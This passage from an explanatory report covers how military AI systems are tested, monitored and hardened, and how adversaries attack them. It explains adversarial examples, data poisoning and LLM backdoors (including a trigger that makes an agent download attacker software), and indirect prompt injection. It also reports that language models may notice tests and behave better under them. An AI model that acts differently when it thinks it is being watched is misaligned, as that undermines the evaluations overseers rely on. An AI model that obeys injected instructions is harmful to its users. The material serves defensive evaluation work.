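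Trials should also include opponents who don't follow a script, because a scripted exercise is unlikely to reveal behaviour that nobody planned for. Even then, a trial of a few weeks can't show how well analysts will concentrate after months of false alarms.

Silent running, or shadow deployment, tests the detector on live video without exposing anyone to its mistakes, because analysts work as before and don't see its output. If analysts find 80 vehicles in a week and the detector finds 72 of them, its estimated detection rate is 90%. This is probably too high, because vehicles that the analysts missed, such as camouflaged ones, are likely to be hard for the detector too. Someone also has to check the detections that analysts didn't report, since some will be false alarms and others real vehicles.

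A staged release gives the detector to a few users first, so the team can see how analysts react to its output, which silent running can't show. One unit might use it on low-risk patrols while analysts continue to review all the video. The team should decide beforehand what results would lead it to expand the release or withdraw the detector, so that pressure to deploy doesn't affect the decision. A small release can still miss rare faults and problems that occur only in other places.

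### Monitoring and retesting

After release, testers need correct labels for some of the live video to find out whether performance is slipping. Analysts can label a random sample of frames, including those in which the detector found nothing. If they check only the alarms, they will not find the vehicles it missed.

According to the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), most current models don't learn by themselves in the field, but engineers may retrain them on new data. Each retrained version needs regression testing, which means repeating earlier tests to check whether the change broke anything.

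Average accuracy can hide this kind of damage. Suppose a new version of the detector corrects 400 errors on 10,000 test images but makes 300 new ones. Its accuracy rises by one percentage point, but if most of the new errors involve military trucks at night, the update may still make the drone worse at its job. Testers should compare the two versions image by image and look at what the new errors have in common.

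Repeating the tests takes people and equipment. Many programmes reduce both once an ordinary system enters service, but the department says AI programmes need to keep paying for them.

### Runtime monitors and fallbacks

Testing won't find every weak spot, so engineers can also limit the damage from those that remain. The Department of Defense describes a design called runtime assurance, in which a monitor checks whether the model can be relied on for each input. If it can't, the system switches to a less capable but more dependable fallback. The drone's fallback might be a simple motion detector or an analyst watching the raw video.

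The monitor can check whether the drone is in a situation that was rare in training, or whether the image or the model's output is unlike anything from training. It can also test whether a tiny change to the image would change the answer. It shouldn't rely on the model's confidence alone, which was badly misleading in the Air Force test that Simpson described.

Testers need to check the monitor, the fallback and the switch between them as well as the model. Suppose the model makes 100 serious errors. The monitor catches 90 of them, and the fallback handles 80 of those correctly. That leaves 20 errors, 10 that the monitor missed and 10 that the fallback got wrong. The monitor will also reject some correct answers, and the fallback may do worse on those than the model would have.

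A human fallback can become overloaded just when it is needed most. If a monitor rejects 1% of 1,000 images an hour, an analyst has ten to check. In thick haze it might reject 60%, leaving the same analyst with 600.

The X-62A's safety pilots could take over from its AI if needed. In the April 2026 tests, the Air Force also tried automatic safety rules that keep an autonomous aircraft within limits set by its users.

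### What can monitoring methods guarantee?

**Drift detection** compares recent inputs with the training data, for example by measuring image brightness or the features the network extracts. A statistical test then estimates how likely a difference of that size would be if nothing had changed. If the test has a 1% false-alarm rate, running it every hour will produce a false alarm about every four days. That rate is guaranteed only for independent samples, and neighbouring video frames are not independent. The test may also miss harmful changes or flag harmless ones.

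**Detection of unfamiliar inputs** works on one image at a time. The software measures how different an image is from the training data and flags it if the difference exceeds a threshold. Engineers can set the threshold so that the software flags about 1% of familiar images. But they can't guarantee what share of unfamiliar images it will catch, because these could look like anything. The software might flag a snowy field but miss a camouflaged tank that looks like ordinary woodland.

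**Conformal prediction** gives a list of possible answers instead of one. Suppose the drone's model has to identify a vehicle as a car, truck or tank, and its users want the right answer to be on the list at least 90% of the time. Engineers would:

1. Run the model on 999 labelled images that it didn't train on.
2. Give each image a score of 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to the correct label.
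3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the 900th, which might be 0.85.
4. For each new image, list every label with a score of 0.85 or less, which means a probability of at least 15%.

If the model gives a new image a 60% probability of showing a truck, 30% for a tank and 10% for a car, the list is "truck or tank". In general, with *n* labelled images and an allowed error rate of *α*, engineers take the score at position (*n* + 1) × (1 − *α*), rounded up.

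The guarantee depends on the new image coming from the same source as the 999 others, an assumption called exchangeability. The score for its correct label is then equally likely to fall at any of the 1,000 ranks, so it has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 900, in which case the correct label is on the list.

*Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) explains that the guarantee holds however bad the model is, but a bad model can produce uninformative lists. For example, the list "car, truck or tank" is always right if those are the only options, but it doesn't help anyone identify the vehicle.

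The 90% is also an average, and *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026) warns that it may not hold for every subgroup. Suppose 90% of the images come from daytime flights, where the list contains the right answer 95% of the time, and 10% come from night flights, where it does so 45% of the time. The average is 90%. If the drone then flies half its missions at night, the average falls to 70%, even though the model and the two kinds of image are unchanged. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) describes the same effect when conditions become harder.

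The guarantee can also fail if the mix of vehicle types changes. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) recommends reweighting the labelled examples to match the new proportions, if engineers know them.

In *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, Lee (2026) measured how badly a real shift can affect these lists. Lee trained models for eight supply-chain tasks on data from before February 2020, set the thresholds with data from the next few months, and tested the models on data from after July 2020, during the pandemic. For every task, the target was for 90% of lists to contain the right answer. That share fell by 0.1 percentage points on one task and by 77.1 on another.

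Three standard drift measures detected a change in all eight tasks, but their readings barely correlated with how much performance fell. Lee found that a model's heavy dependence on one feature of the data was a better warning sign. This sign worked well for one common type of decision-tree model but much less well for neural networks, so it may not help with a drone's detector. Although the tasks used business records rather than images, the results show why engineers should respond to a drift alarm by labelling some new data and testing the model again, rather than treating the alarm as a measure of how much performance has fallen.

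### Testing general-purpose models

A vehicle detector does one task, but users can ask a language model to do almost anything. Testers therefore have to find out which tasks the model does reliably, in addition to measuring how well it does the ones they had in mind. The Department of Defense notes that even ChatGPT's developers were somewhat surprised that it could write computer programs. In February 2025 the department described testing of generative AI as still in its infancy.

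New versions also arrive faster than a traditional test programme can assess them. In March 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence asked companies to submit proposals by 24 March for a system to evaluate AI models. DefenseScoop (2026) reports that they wanted the system to assess any developer's AI against criteria set by the government. *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned* (Peck, 2026) reports that it should test new models as they come out, simulate poor network connections and attack the models automatically.

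The request also called for comparing people working alone, AI working alone and the two working together. This requirement is sensible but much harder to automate than a set of questions with known answers, because somebody has to recruit users and design realistic missions. *The Pentagon's AI Problem Isn't Algorithms, It's Evaluation*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the lack of proper evaluation and benchmarks is the core problem in the department's rapid adoption of AI.

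Language models can also detect signs that they are being tested. Developers have reported that recent models sometimes write in their reasoning that a task looks like a test. If a model behaves better when it detects these signs, its failure rate will be lower in testing than in real use, and running more of the same tests won't correct the error. A model may also detect these signs without mentioning them in its reasoning.

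Testers can reduce this problem by using recordings of real tasks and comparing the results with a sample of the model's actual work. They may have no such sample for dangerous situations that rarely occur in real use.

### Safety cases

Engineers can bring together the evidence from all these stages in a safety case, as Waymo does for new software versions. They start with a specific claim, such as that the drone's detector is safe for helping analysts find vehicles by day, below 500 metres and in no more than light haze. They then divide this claim into smaller ones and give evidence for each.

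The Department of Defense uses a similar approach called an assurance package. The package must show that the model does its job dependably, doesn't do undesirable things, and will be used correctly by the people who work with it. For the drone, the evidence might include detection rates under different conditions, tests of the monitor, and results from trials with ordinary analysts.

A safety case is weak if the evidence doesn't match the claim. Test results from an earlier version of the model, or from a different camera, can't support a claim about the current drone without an explanation of why they still apply. Vague claims also weaken a safety case. "The detector performs well in normal conditions" is almost impossible to disprove because "well" and "normal" are undefined.

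Several pieces of evidence may also depend on the same assumption. If engineers built the test set, the simulator and the monitor from the same summer footage, all three could miss the same problem in winter. Counting them as independent evidence would make the case look much stronger than it is.

The department describes an analysis by Cummings (2024) of two accidents involving cars from the self-driving company Cruise. In one, a car dragged a pedestrian, and in the other, a car hit an articulated bus. Cummings found that oversight, design, maintenance and testing were each supposed to provide some protection, but weaknesses in all four combined to allow the accidents. A safety case that relies on several layers of protection therefore needs evidence that they won't all fail together.

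People who want to release a system also have an incentive to look for evidence in its favour. Independent reviewers can try to disprove claims about the system, but they need access to the test results. Seif and colleagues note that data from developers' own tests are usually proprietary and unavailable to the Department of Defense. The department advises its programmes to secure access in their contracts.

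Finally, the case should list the conditions that would make it invalid, such as a new camera, a retrained model or a detection rate below an agreed limit. Otherwise, people may keep relying on it long after the system it describes has changed.

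## How can an adversary make a deployed model fail?

An adversary can change what a model's sensors observe, interfere with the sensors or the data link, or tamper with the training data or the model. Many such attacks succeed almost every time in the laboratory but work much less well in the physical world. A simple disguise or plain radio noise may be more practical there.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) sets out NIST's standard names for attacks that exploit the way models learn from data. It leaves conventional cyberattacks to other taxonomies. The table uses NIST's names along with the usual names for older kinds of attack.

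| Where the attack enters | Example | Name |
|---|---|---|
| The scene | A patterned sticker on a road sign | Evasion |
| The sensor | Radio noise that drowns out a radar echo | Jamming or spoofing |
| The data link | Altered or delayed video | Conventional cyberattack |
| The training data | Misleading examples on a public website | Data poisoning |
| The model or its updates | A downloaded model with a hidden trigger | Model poisoning or supply-chain attack |
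| Text that a language model reads | An email containing instructions to the model | Indirect prompt injection |

The taxonomy also sorts attacks by their goal. An integrity violation makes the model give wrong answers, for example by hiding a tank from it. An availability breakdown makes the system useless, for example by overwhelming it. A privacy compromise reveals the training data or the model's inner workings. An attacker can use a stolen model to design better evasion attacks.

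### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a model gets it wrong. Call the original image *x*, the correct answer *y* and the model's error *L*. The attacker looks for a change *d* that makes the error as large as possible without altering any pixel by more than a small amount *e*:

maximise *L*(*x* + *d*, *y*), subject to |*d*ᵢ| ≤ *e* for every pixel *i*.

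If *e* is small enough, a person won't notice the difference.

A linear classifier shows how such small changes can have a large effect. Suppose it multiplies each pixel's brightness, on a scale from 0 to 1, by a weight of either +0.05 or −0.05 and adds up the results. If the total is above zero, it reports a missile launcher. A 10,000-pixel photograph of a launcher scores +3, which the standard (logistic) conversion turns into a probability of 95%.

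The attacker darkens every pixel with a positive weight and brightens every pixel with a negative weight, each by 0.01. That is two or three steps on the 256-step scale of an ordinary digital image. Each change lowers the score by 0.0005, but together the 10,000 changes lower it by 5, to −2. The probability of a launcher falls to 12%.

Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically move the score by about 0.05, a hundredth as much. Passing a stress test with random noise is therefore weak evidence that a model can withstand a deliberate attack.

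A neural network responds roughly linearly to very small changes in its input, so an attacker can calculate which way to change each pixel, make a small change, and repeat.

This calculation requires a copy of the model, which makes it a white-box attack. In a black-box attack, the attacker doesn't know how the model works inside. The attacker can send it altered inputs and learn from its answers, which typically takes fewer than 1,000 inputs with recent techniques. The attacker can also train a substitute model and find inputs that fool it. Those inputs often fool the real model too, because models trained for the same task tend to draw similar boundaries between categories.

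In the 2022 RAND study *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues measured how much the attacker's knowledge matters. They trained a small network to sort images into ten categories, then attacked it while varying how much the attacker knew.

| What the attacker knew | Model's accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| No attack | 73 |
| Everything, including the weights | 8 |
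| Training data and network design | 10 |
| Training data only | 16 |
| Network design only | 15 |
| None of these | 18 |

Secrecy gave the defender little protection. Even the least informed attacker reduced accuracy to 18%, compared with 10% for random guessing. But the attacker could alter every pixel digitally, which is rarely possible in the field. The researchers also suspect that the images in this dataset are so alike that the attacker's substitute model closely resembled the real one.

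### Patches, camouflage and decoys

An attacker with no access to the digital image has to change the scene. One method is to print a patch, a conspicuous pattern that covers part of an object but strongly affects the model's answer. A patch has to keep working as the distance, angle and light change, so attackers design it using many simulated views. Researchers have printed spectacle frames that cause face recognition systems to miss or misidentify the wearer, and stickers that cause a model to misread road signs.

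An adversary can also use ordinary camouflage, which needs no such calculation. Netting breaks up the outline of a vehicle and makes the vehicle look more like the background, which can fool people as well as models. It may also make the vehicle look unlike anything in the training data, which has the same effect as an accidental distribution shift.

Decoys make a detector report things that aren't there. Suppose a detector finds 90 of 100 real launchers, and the enemy puts out 300 decoys that fool it half the time. Even with no other false alarms, its precision falls to 90 / (90 + 150), or about 38%. The detector still finds the same 90 launchers, but the people who check its alarms lose time on the decoys and may come to distrust the system. Decoys also carry a risk for the enemy, because defenders who recognise them can use them as training examples.

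### Jamming, spoofing and the data link

Jamming drowns out a real signal with noise. A jammer on a target has an advantage over a distant radar because the radar's pulse has to travel out and back, while the jamming travels only one way. The echo weakens with the fourth power of distance and the jamming with the square, so doubling the distance makes the echo 16 times weaker but the jamming only 4 times weaker. As the radar gets closer, the echo eventually becomes strong enough to stand out from the jamming.

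Spoofing replaces the real signal with a plausible false one, such as a fake radar echo or satellite-navigation signal. A drone with false navigation data might recognise a truck correctly but put it in the wrong place on the map. Checking the recognition model would not reveal the error. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research on jamming or spoofing the cameras, radar and lidar (laser-based distance sensors) of self-driving vehicles.

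Simple ways of deceiving sensors are much older than AI. In July 1943, British bombers attacking Hamburg dropped strips of metal foil that filled German radar screens with false echoes. The crews needed to know only the radar's wavelength, not how it processed its signals.

An attacker who reaches the data link can alter, delay or block the data on its way to the model. For instance, replaying old video of an empty road would make a working detector report that the road is still empty. Zhang and colleagues left such attacks out of their study because the attacker would have to break into the defender's network, and could then launch more destructive attacks.

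### Poisoned data and hidden triggers

Data poisoning is tampering with training data so that the resulting model misbehaves. Some poisoning makes a model worse at everything, which ordinary tests usually detect. Targeted poisoning affects only a few chosen inputs, such as photos of one person's face.

A backdoor makes the model misbehave only when its input contains a trigger. For example, an attacker could add photographs of various people in unusual sunglasses to a face recognition dataset and label them all as the same employee. The trained model might then identify anyone in those sunglasses as that employee. It would still score normally on held-out images without the trigger.

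Retraining a model on field data gives attackers another chance to poison it. Vassilev and colleagues describe this risk for software that detects attacks on industrial equipment. During retraining, an attacker can imitate the readings of a corrupted sensor, so that a later attack looks normal. They also report that Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day in 2016 because users had taught it to misbehave, and that at about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails trying to corrupt Gmail's spam filter.

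An attacker can also poison a model directly, by publishing a pretrained one with a backdoor or by tampering with an update. Some backdoors remain after a customer fine-tunes the model on clean data. In federated learning, where many devices help train a shared model, a single compromised device can send harmful changes.

#### How much poison does a language model need?

Developers train language models on huge amounts of text from the public web, where anyone can publish. Earlier studies assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of this text, which would make larger models harder to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, planting documents in the training data that taught the models to produce gibberish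 after a trigger phrase.

About 250 poisoned documents were enough for the attack to work at every model size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, these documents made up only 0.00016% of the training text. The attack did not work with 100 documents.

Gibberish is a fairly mild failure, and Souly and colleagues measured it before the further training that turns a model into an assistant. In a related experiment, the trigger made a model switch from English to German, and more training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor.

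In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a more dangerous backdoor could survive later training. They poisoned 0.1% of the initial training text for three small models, then used only clean data to turn them into agents that run commands on a computer. The trigger was meant to make an agent issue a command that would download and run the attacker's software.

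The researchers gave each agent 32 tries at every test prompt containing the trigger. The largest model, with 4 billion parameters, issued the command at least once for 92.7% of prompts, compared with 13.1% for the smallest. A chance of only about 8% per try would produce the higher figure, so the attack may still fail on most tries. But a deployed agent may encounter the trigger many times, and one success can be enough. A different trigger worked for only 10.5% of prompts on a model of the same size. Neither backdoor noticeably affected the models' scores on ordinary tests.

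In their main experiment, Hu and colleagues used about 100 million tokens (words or parts of words) of poisoned data, compared with 420,000 for Souly and colleagues. Hu and colleagues' attack still worked some of the time with about 500,000 tokens.

The attacker also has to get the text into the training data. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) simulated planting it in public website comments. They estimated that 3.4% of pages had comments, 71.9% of planted comments would survive text extraction, and 5.5% of those would pass the filters. Together, these give a success rate of about 0.13%, so getting 250 documents into the dataset would take roughly 190,000 attempts. The researchers consider that feasible with automated posting, but they didn't try it on live websites, and AI companies may filter their data more strictly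 than the public methods in the simulation.

It is unclear whether larger models are more vulnerable. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, the attack worked better on larger models. Graf and colleagues taught models to favour one company over another, and after instruction training on clean data, the larger models kept less of this bias. The two studies planted different behaviours, and all of their models were far smaller than today's leading ones.

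### Instructions hidden in text

A language model receives its user's request and any documents it needs as one stream of text. It has no completely reliable way to separate instructions from information, so a sentence in a document can act as a command. For example, an analyst might ask a model to summarise 50 field reports. If the enemy wrote one of them, that report could include an instruction to leave a certain bridge out of the summary.

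The NIST taxonomy distinguishes direct prompt injection, in which the user types malicious instructions, from indirect prompt injection, in which someone else puts them in text the model will read. Indirect attackers don't need access to the model or its training data, and they can hide the instructions in parts of a web page that people don't normally see.

Researchers have used this method to make models give false summaries, stop using a search tool and forward private emails. An injected email can also contain an instruction to forward that email to everyone in the user's address book. The risk is greater for agents, because they can act on a hidden instruction by running software or sending data. Existing defences don't stop every such attack.

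### How practical are these attacks?

Zhang and colleagues filmed a Jeep from a drone at heights of up to 400 feet to test whether patches could hide a vehicle from the air. They gave the attacker full knowledge of three detection models. Patches added digitally to the images reduced detection almost to zero. Printed patches on and around the Jeep sometimes stopped the models from locating it correctly, but they failed above about 100 feet because the camera couldn't resolve the pattern. The researchers estimate that a patch would have to be at least the size of a football field to work at realistic surveillance distances.

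They also calculate that a patch that hid a vehicle in 99% of video frames would still reveal it about once every 3.3 seconds, at 30 frames per second. This assumes that errors in successive frames are independent, which they usually aren't, so the vehicle could stay hidden for much longer.

Crude changes to recordings caused more errors than a sophisticated attack in a test of software that identifies speakers by voice. The software was right 82% of the time on unaltered recordings. Its accuracy fell to 70% with a calculated adversarial change, 56% with plain static, and 32% with a slightly lower sampling rate. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the adversarial method, which was designed to fool transcription software.

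#### Do several kinds of sensor stop the attack?

Zhang and colleagues recommend combining different kinds of sensor because an enemy would need a separate trick for each. A printed pattern that fools a camera, for example, has no effect on a radar. They simulated an attack on radar using foot-wide metal reflectors placed on vehicles. The reflectors reduced a detection model's average precision from 57% to 32%, but retraining the model on images with reflectors restored it to 56%. The reflectors also make bright spots that could attract attention.

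The researchers didn't test an attack on a system that combines sensors. Having several sensors isn't enough if the software combines them badly. They give the example of an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car had cameras, radar and lidar, but its software kept changing its classification of the pedestrian and each time discarded the record of the pedestrian's past movement. An enemy may also find one measure that works against several sensors, such as a shed with a metal roof, which hides a vehicle from both cameras and radar overhead.

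#### Tests on commercial cars

Wang and colleagues tested three published methods for hiding road signs on four car models from 2023 and 2024. The attacks succeeded in 2 of 30 combinations of car, sign and method, or 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% when the original papers tested them on unfamiliar models. Both successful attacks hid a stop sign from the same car model in all three runs.

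The cars' memory may be one reason for the attacks' failures. Three of the four cars remembered a sign for at least a minute after it disappeared, until they had driven past its position. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work every time the car could detect the sign. An attack that works 90% of the time would succeed only 35% of the time if the car had ten independent chances to detect the sign (0.9^10). Memory helps attacks that create a false sign, because these need to work only once. An attack with a 10% chance of working each time would succeed 65% of the time over ten independent chances. Wang and colleagues didn't test false signs on the cars.

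They drove at 5 miles per hour on sunny afternoons and made only three runs for each combination. If all three attacks fail, the failure-free formula rules out only success rates above 63%. The older *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports that altered signs consistently fooled a commercial car's recognition system in real driving conditions. Together, the results suggest that vulnerability depends heavily on the product, and that a high success rate on a research model is a poor guide to how vulnerable a product is.

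#### What real attackers have done

Most of the real evasion attempts that Vassilev and colleagues describe used simple methods. In the second half of 2020, the identity-checking company ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool the face checks it ran for US state agencies. People used masks, deepfakes or pictures of someone else. The figure includes attempts whether or not they succeeded. According to federal prosecutors, a man in New Jersey got fake driving licences past the checks by wearing wigs, as part of a $2.5 million fraud.

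Researchers examined 4,600 web pages that a commercial detector of phishing (fraudulent) sites had marked as uncertain, and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had used simple tricks, such as cropping or blurring images, instead of calculating which change would best fool the detector. This sample can't show how many pages fooled the detector completely, because the detector would not have marked those as uncertain.

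### Why past failure rates don't predict future attacks

A measured failure rate is an average over the conditions in the test, and an enemy can change how often those conditions occur. Suppose a detector misses 60% of vehicles under netting at dusk and 0.4% of all others. If only 1% of the test vehicles were under netting at dusk, its overall miss rate in the test is about 1%. Once the enemy discovers this weakness and moves vehicles only under netting at dusk, the miss rate rises to 60%, even though the detector hasn't changed.

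Attackers can also choose the method that works best. The 6.7% success rate on commercial cars is an average over many attacks, most of which never worked. Someone who could practise on the vulnerable model would keep only the two that did. These might work on every car with the same software, so a single discovery could lead to a common-cause failure across a whole fleet.

Test results also go out of date as attackers find new methods. Vassilev and colleagues warn that evaluations measure vulnerability at one moment and may miss weaknesses that people with more time, resources or luck could find.

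Defenders can adapt too. Zhang and colleagues compare this contest to the one over radar in the Second World War, when each side kept finding ways to counter the other's equipment. They estimate that once engineers have identified an attack, they need days to weeks to develop a software patch or other countermeasure. Installing a software update then takes only hours, although training people may take weeks. Noticing the attack could take much longer, because a detector gives no alert when it misses a vehicle. If it starts finding fewer vehicles, the enemy may have left the area or learned how to hide.

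## What does hardening involve, and how much protection does it give?

Hardening means making deliberate interference with a system harder or less damaging. Developers can train a model to resist small changes to its input. On standard image tests, this training raises accuracy under attack from about zero to between 62% and 75%. It gives little protection against attacks the developers didn't plan for, so the rest of the system has to limit the damage when an attack succeeds.

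### Adversarial training

In adversarial training, developers attack their own model throughout training and teach it the correct answers to the altered inputs. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, describe this as a min-max problem:

minimise over *θ* the average of [ max over *d* of *L*(*θ*, *x* + *d*, *y*) ], subject to |*d*ᵢ| ≤ *e* for every pixel *i*.

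Here *θ* are the model's coefficients, and the other symbols mean the same as in the attacker's formula in the previous section. The inner part is the attacker's problem of finding the change *d* that causes the largest error. The outer part is the developers' problem of finding coefficients that keep that largest error small.

Nobody can find the worst change exactly for a large network, so developers approximate it. For each batch of training images, they:

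1. Shift every pixel by a small random amount within the limit *e*.
2. Calculate which way to change each pixel to increase the model's error, and move it a small step in that direction.
3. Pull back any pixel that is now more than *e* from its original value.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several times.
5. Adjust the model's coefficients to reduce its error on the altered images, using the original labels.

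Mądry and colleagues first tried adversarial training on handwritten digits. An ordinary model got 99.2% of the digits right, but only 6.4% after a simple one-step attack. An adversarially trained model got 98.8% right without an attack and 89.3% under the strongest attack they tried. The method worked less well on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. It lowered accuracy without an attack from 95.2% to 87.3%, and accuracy under the strongest attack was 45.8%.

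The attack used in training has to be strong. Models trained against a one-step attack with a large limit on how much it could change each image learned to handle that attack, but not one with several steps. The network also has to be large enough. Some small networks failed to learn the task and produced the same answer for every image.

Even a well-trained model resists only the kind of change it was trained on. In the digit experiment, accuracy dropped sharply once the changes were slightly larger than the largest used in training.

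### What adversarial training costs

Training against a ten-step attack makes each training step take nine times as much computing, according to Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. Their best CIFAR-10 model needed more than 10²¹ operations and hundreds of millions of mostly synthetic images, and it classified 73.7% of images correctly under attack.

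More computing power probably won't make image classifiers fully resistant to attack. Bartoldson and colleagues predict that accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, a standard image-recognition test, will level off near 90%. Reaching that level with current methods would take about 10³⁰ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best AI chips of the time. Part of the remaining 10% comes from the test itself, because some attacks change what the picture appears to show. Of the 2,629 altered images that fooled their best model, the researchers judged 727 invalid because people couldn't reliably recognise them either. That human check was small, and its three testers were members of the research team.

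Adversarial training also makes a model worse at its ordinary job. The usual comparison of defended models is *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard that Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues set up. It tests every model with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared all 186 defended models on the leaderboard with undefended ones. These are the results for CIFAR-10 and for ImageNet, the larger set of photographs described earlier:

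| | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Largest change to each pixel, out of 255 | 8 | 4 |
| Most robust model, under attack (%) | 75.3 | 62.1 |
| Most robust model, no attack (%) | 93.6 | 78.8 |
| Best undefended model, no attack (%) | 99.5 | 91.0 |
| Average accuracy lost compared with a similar undefended network (points) | 7.6 | 8.5 |

The last row is the fairest measure of the performance lost to adversarial training, because the best undefended models often have quite different designs from the defended ones. An undefended model is close to useless under attack. CodeSOTA's *Adversarial Attacks* lists AutoAttack as succeeding every time against an undefended network on CIFAR-10.

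Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how often attacks happen. Even if the best undefended CIFAR-10 model got every attacked image wrong, it would still give more correct answers overall than the most robust model unless attackers altered more than about 7% of the images. For ImageNet, the figure is about 16%. But an error chosen by an attacker may do far more harm than an ordinary one, so a team might reasonably accept the loss of accuracy even if attacks were much rarer.

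The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, but more recent work reports the same trade-off. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) describes an add-on that raised one small network's accuracy under a combination of attacks by about 5 points but slightly reduced its ordinary accuracy.

### Why testers have to know the defence

A defence can stop every known attack and still fail against someone who studies it. For example, it might disrupt the calculation attackers normally use to find weak spots without removing the weak spots. An attacker who understands this can look for them another way.

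Many published defences have failed when other researchers tested them. Carlini and Wagner showed in 2016 that defensive distillation, a defence proposed in 2015, didn't work. In 2017 they got past ten methods for detecting adversarial examples. When other researchers retested published defences with AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, almost all of them did worse than their developers had reported. Croce and colleagues, who test defences with AutoAttack, also invite attacks designed for particular models, because developers could otherwise build defences that beat only AutoAttack.

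The same has happened with language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 recent defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks, in which users try to make a model break its developer's rules. The developers of most of these defences had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

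The original tests had mostly used fixed lists of known attacks or general-purpose attack software run with little computing power. Nasr and colleagues argue that testing was better in image recognition a decade earlier. Testing is also harder for language models. Simple programs find adversarial images better than people can, but skilled people still find attacks on language models that automated methods miss, so a convincing test needs both skilled people and automated methods.

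These results show that a determined attacker can break the defences, but not how much effort it takes. Nasr and colleagues deliberately assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power. A defence that stops copied attacks may still be useful against casual attackers, as long as nobody relies on it to protect something valuable.

### Certified robustness

Some defences have a mathematical proof that no change to the input below a certain size can alter the model's answer. The main method for large image models is randomised smoothing. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved the strongest possible guarantee for the usual version of this method.

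The system makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, and runs the model on all of them. The most common answer wins. If the model gives the winning answer on a share *pA* of noisy copies and the runner-up on a share *pB*, the winner can't change as long as the total alteration to the image is smaller than

*R* = (*s*/2) × (*F*(*pA*) − *F*(*pB*)).

Here *s* is the standard deviation of the noise, with pixel brightness measured from 0 to 1, and *F* is the inverse normal distribution function. It converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so *F*(0.9) is about 1.28 and *F*(0.1) is about −1.28. With *s* = 0.5, *pA* = 0.9 and *pB* = 0.1,

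*R* = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) ≈ 0.64.

The method works because noisy copies of a slightly altered image look much like noisy copies of the original. In this example, an alteration of size 0.3 could reduce the winning answer's share from 90% to as low as 75%. An alteration of size 0.64 could reduce it to 50%, and another answer might win.

The size of an alteration is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values. An alteration of size 0.64 could change one value by 163 steps on the 255-step scale, or 100 values by 16 steps each. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values, and an attacker who changed them all equally could move each by less than half a step. The ImageNet attacks on RobustBench can change every value by four steps, for a total size of about 6.1. The proof therefore covers changes only about a tenth as large as those in the ordinary test.

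Nobody can calculate *pA* exactly, so the system estimates it from a sample. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) used 10,000 noisy copies of each image and a confidence level of 99.9%. Even if the model gives the same answer on all 10,000, the failure-free formula shows only that *pA* is at least 99.93%. With *s* = 0.5, this limits the guarantee to about 1.6.

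Hedayatnia and colleagues also used a second model to remove most of the noise before classifying each copy. The table shows the share of ImageNet photographs that the original method and theirs classified correctly with a guarantee of at least the given size. Ordinary accuracy is in brackets.

| Guaranteed size of change | 2019 method (%) | 2025 method (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49 (67) | 74 (79) |
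| 1.0 | 37 (57) | 64 (79) |
| 2.0 | 19 (57) | 40 (68) |
| 3.0 | 12 (44) | 29 (68) |

This is a big improvement, although the newer results come from only 100 photographs, so the 74% figure has a margin of error of about 9 points. More noise makes larger guarantees possible but hides more of the picture, which is why ordinary accuracy drops in the lower rows of the table. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) tries to improve this trade-off by varying the amount of noise between images.

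The amount of computation required is a serious obstacle. Certifying every frame of a 30-frame-per-second video using 10,000 copies of each would mean running both models 300,000 times a second. A system could use fewer copies, but its guarantees would be smaller.

#### What the guarantee leaves out

A patch changes a small area of an image by a large amount. If it covers 5% of a 224-by-224 image and changes each value there by half the brightness scale, the change has a size of about 43, nearly 70 times the guarantee in the example. Rotating or shifting the camera slightly can change almost every pixel. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) cites earlier findings that leading models were vulnerable to rotations and shifts, and that changing only colours could reduce accuracy on CIFAR-10 below 10%.

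Certification proves that limited changes to an image won't change the system's answer, but not that the answer is right. A decoy can therefore fool the system without any alteration to the image. If a wooden launcher looks like a real one, the system might certify the answer "launcher" by a large margin. Certification also can't show that the training data weren't poisoned.

### Checking one sensor against another

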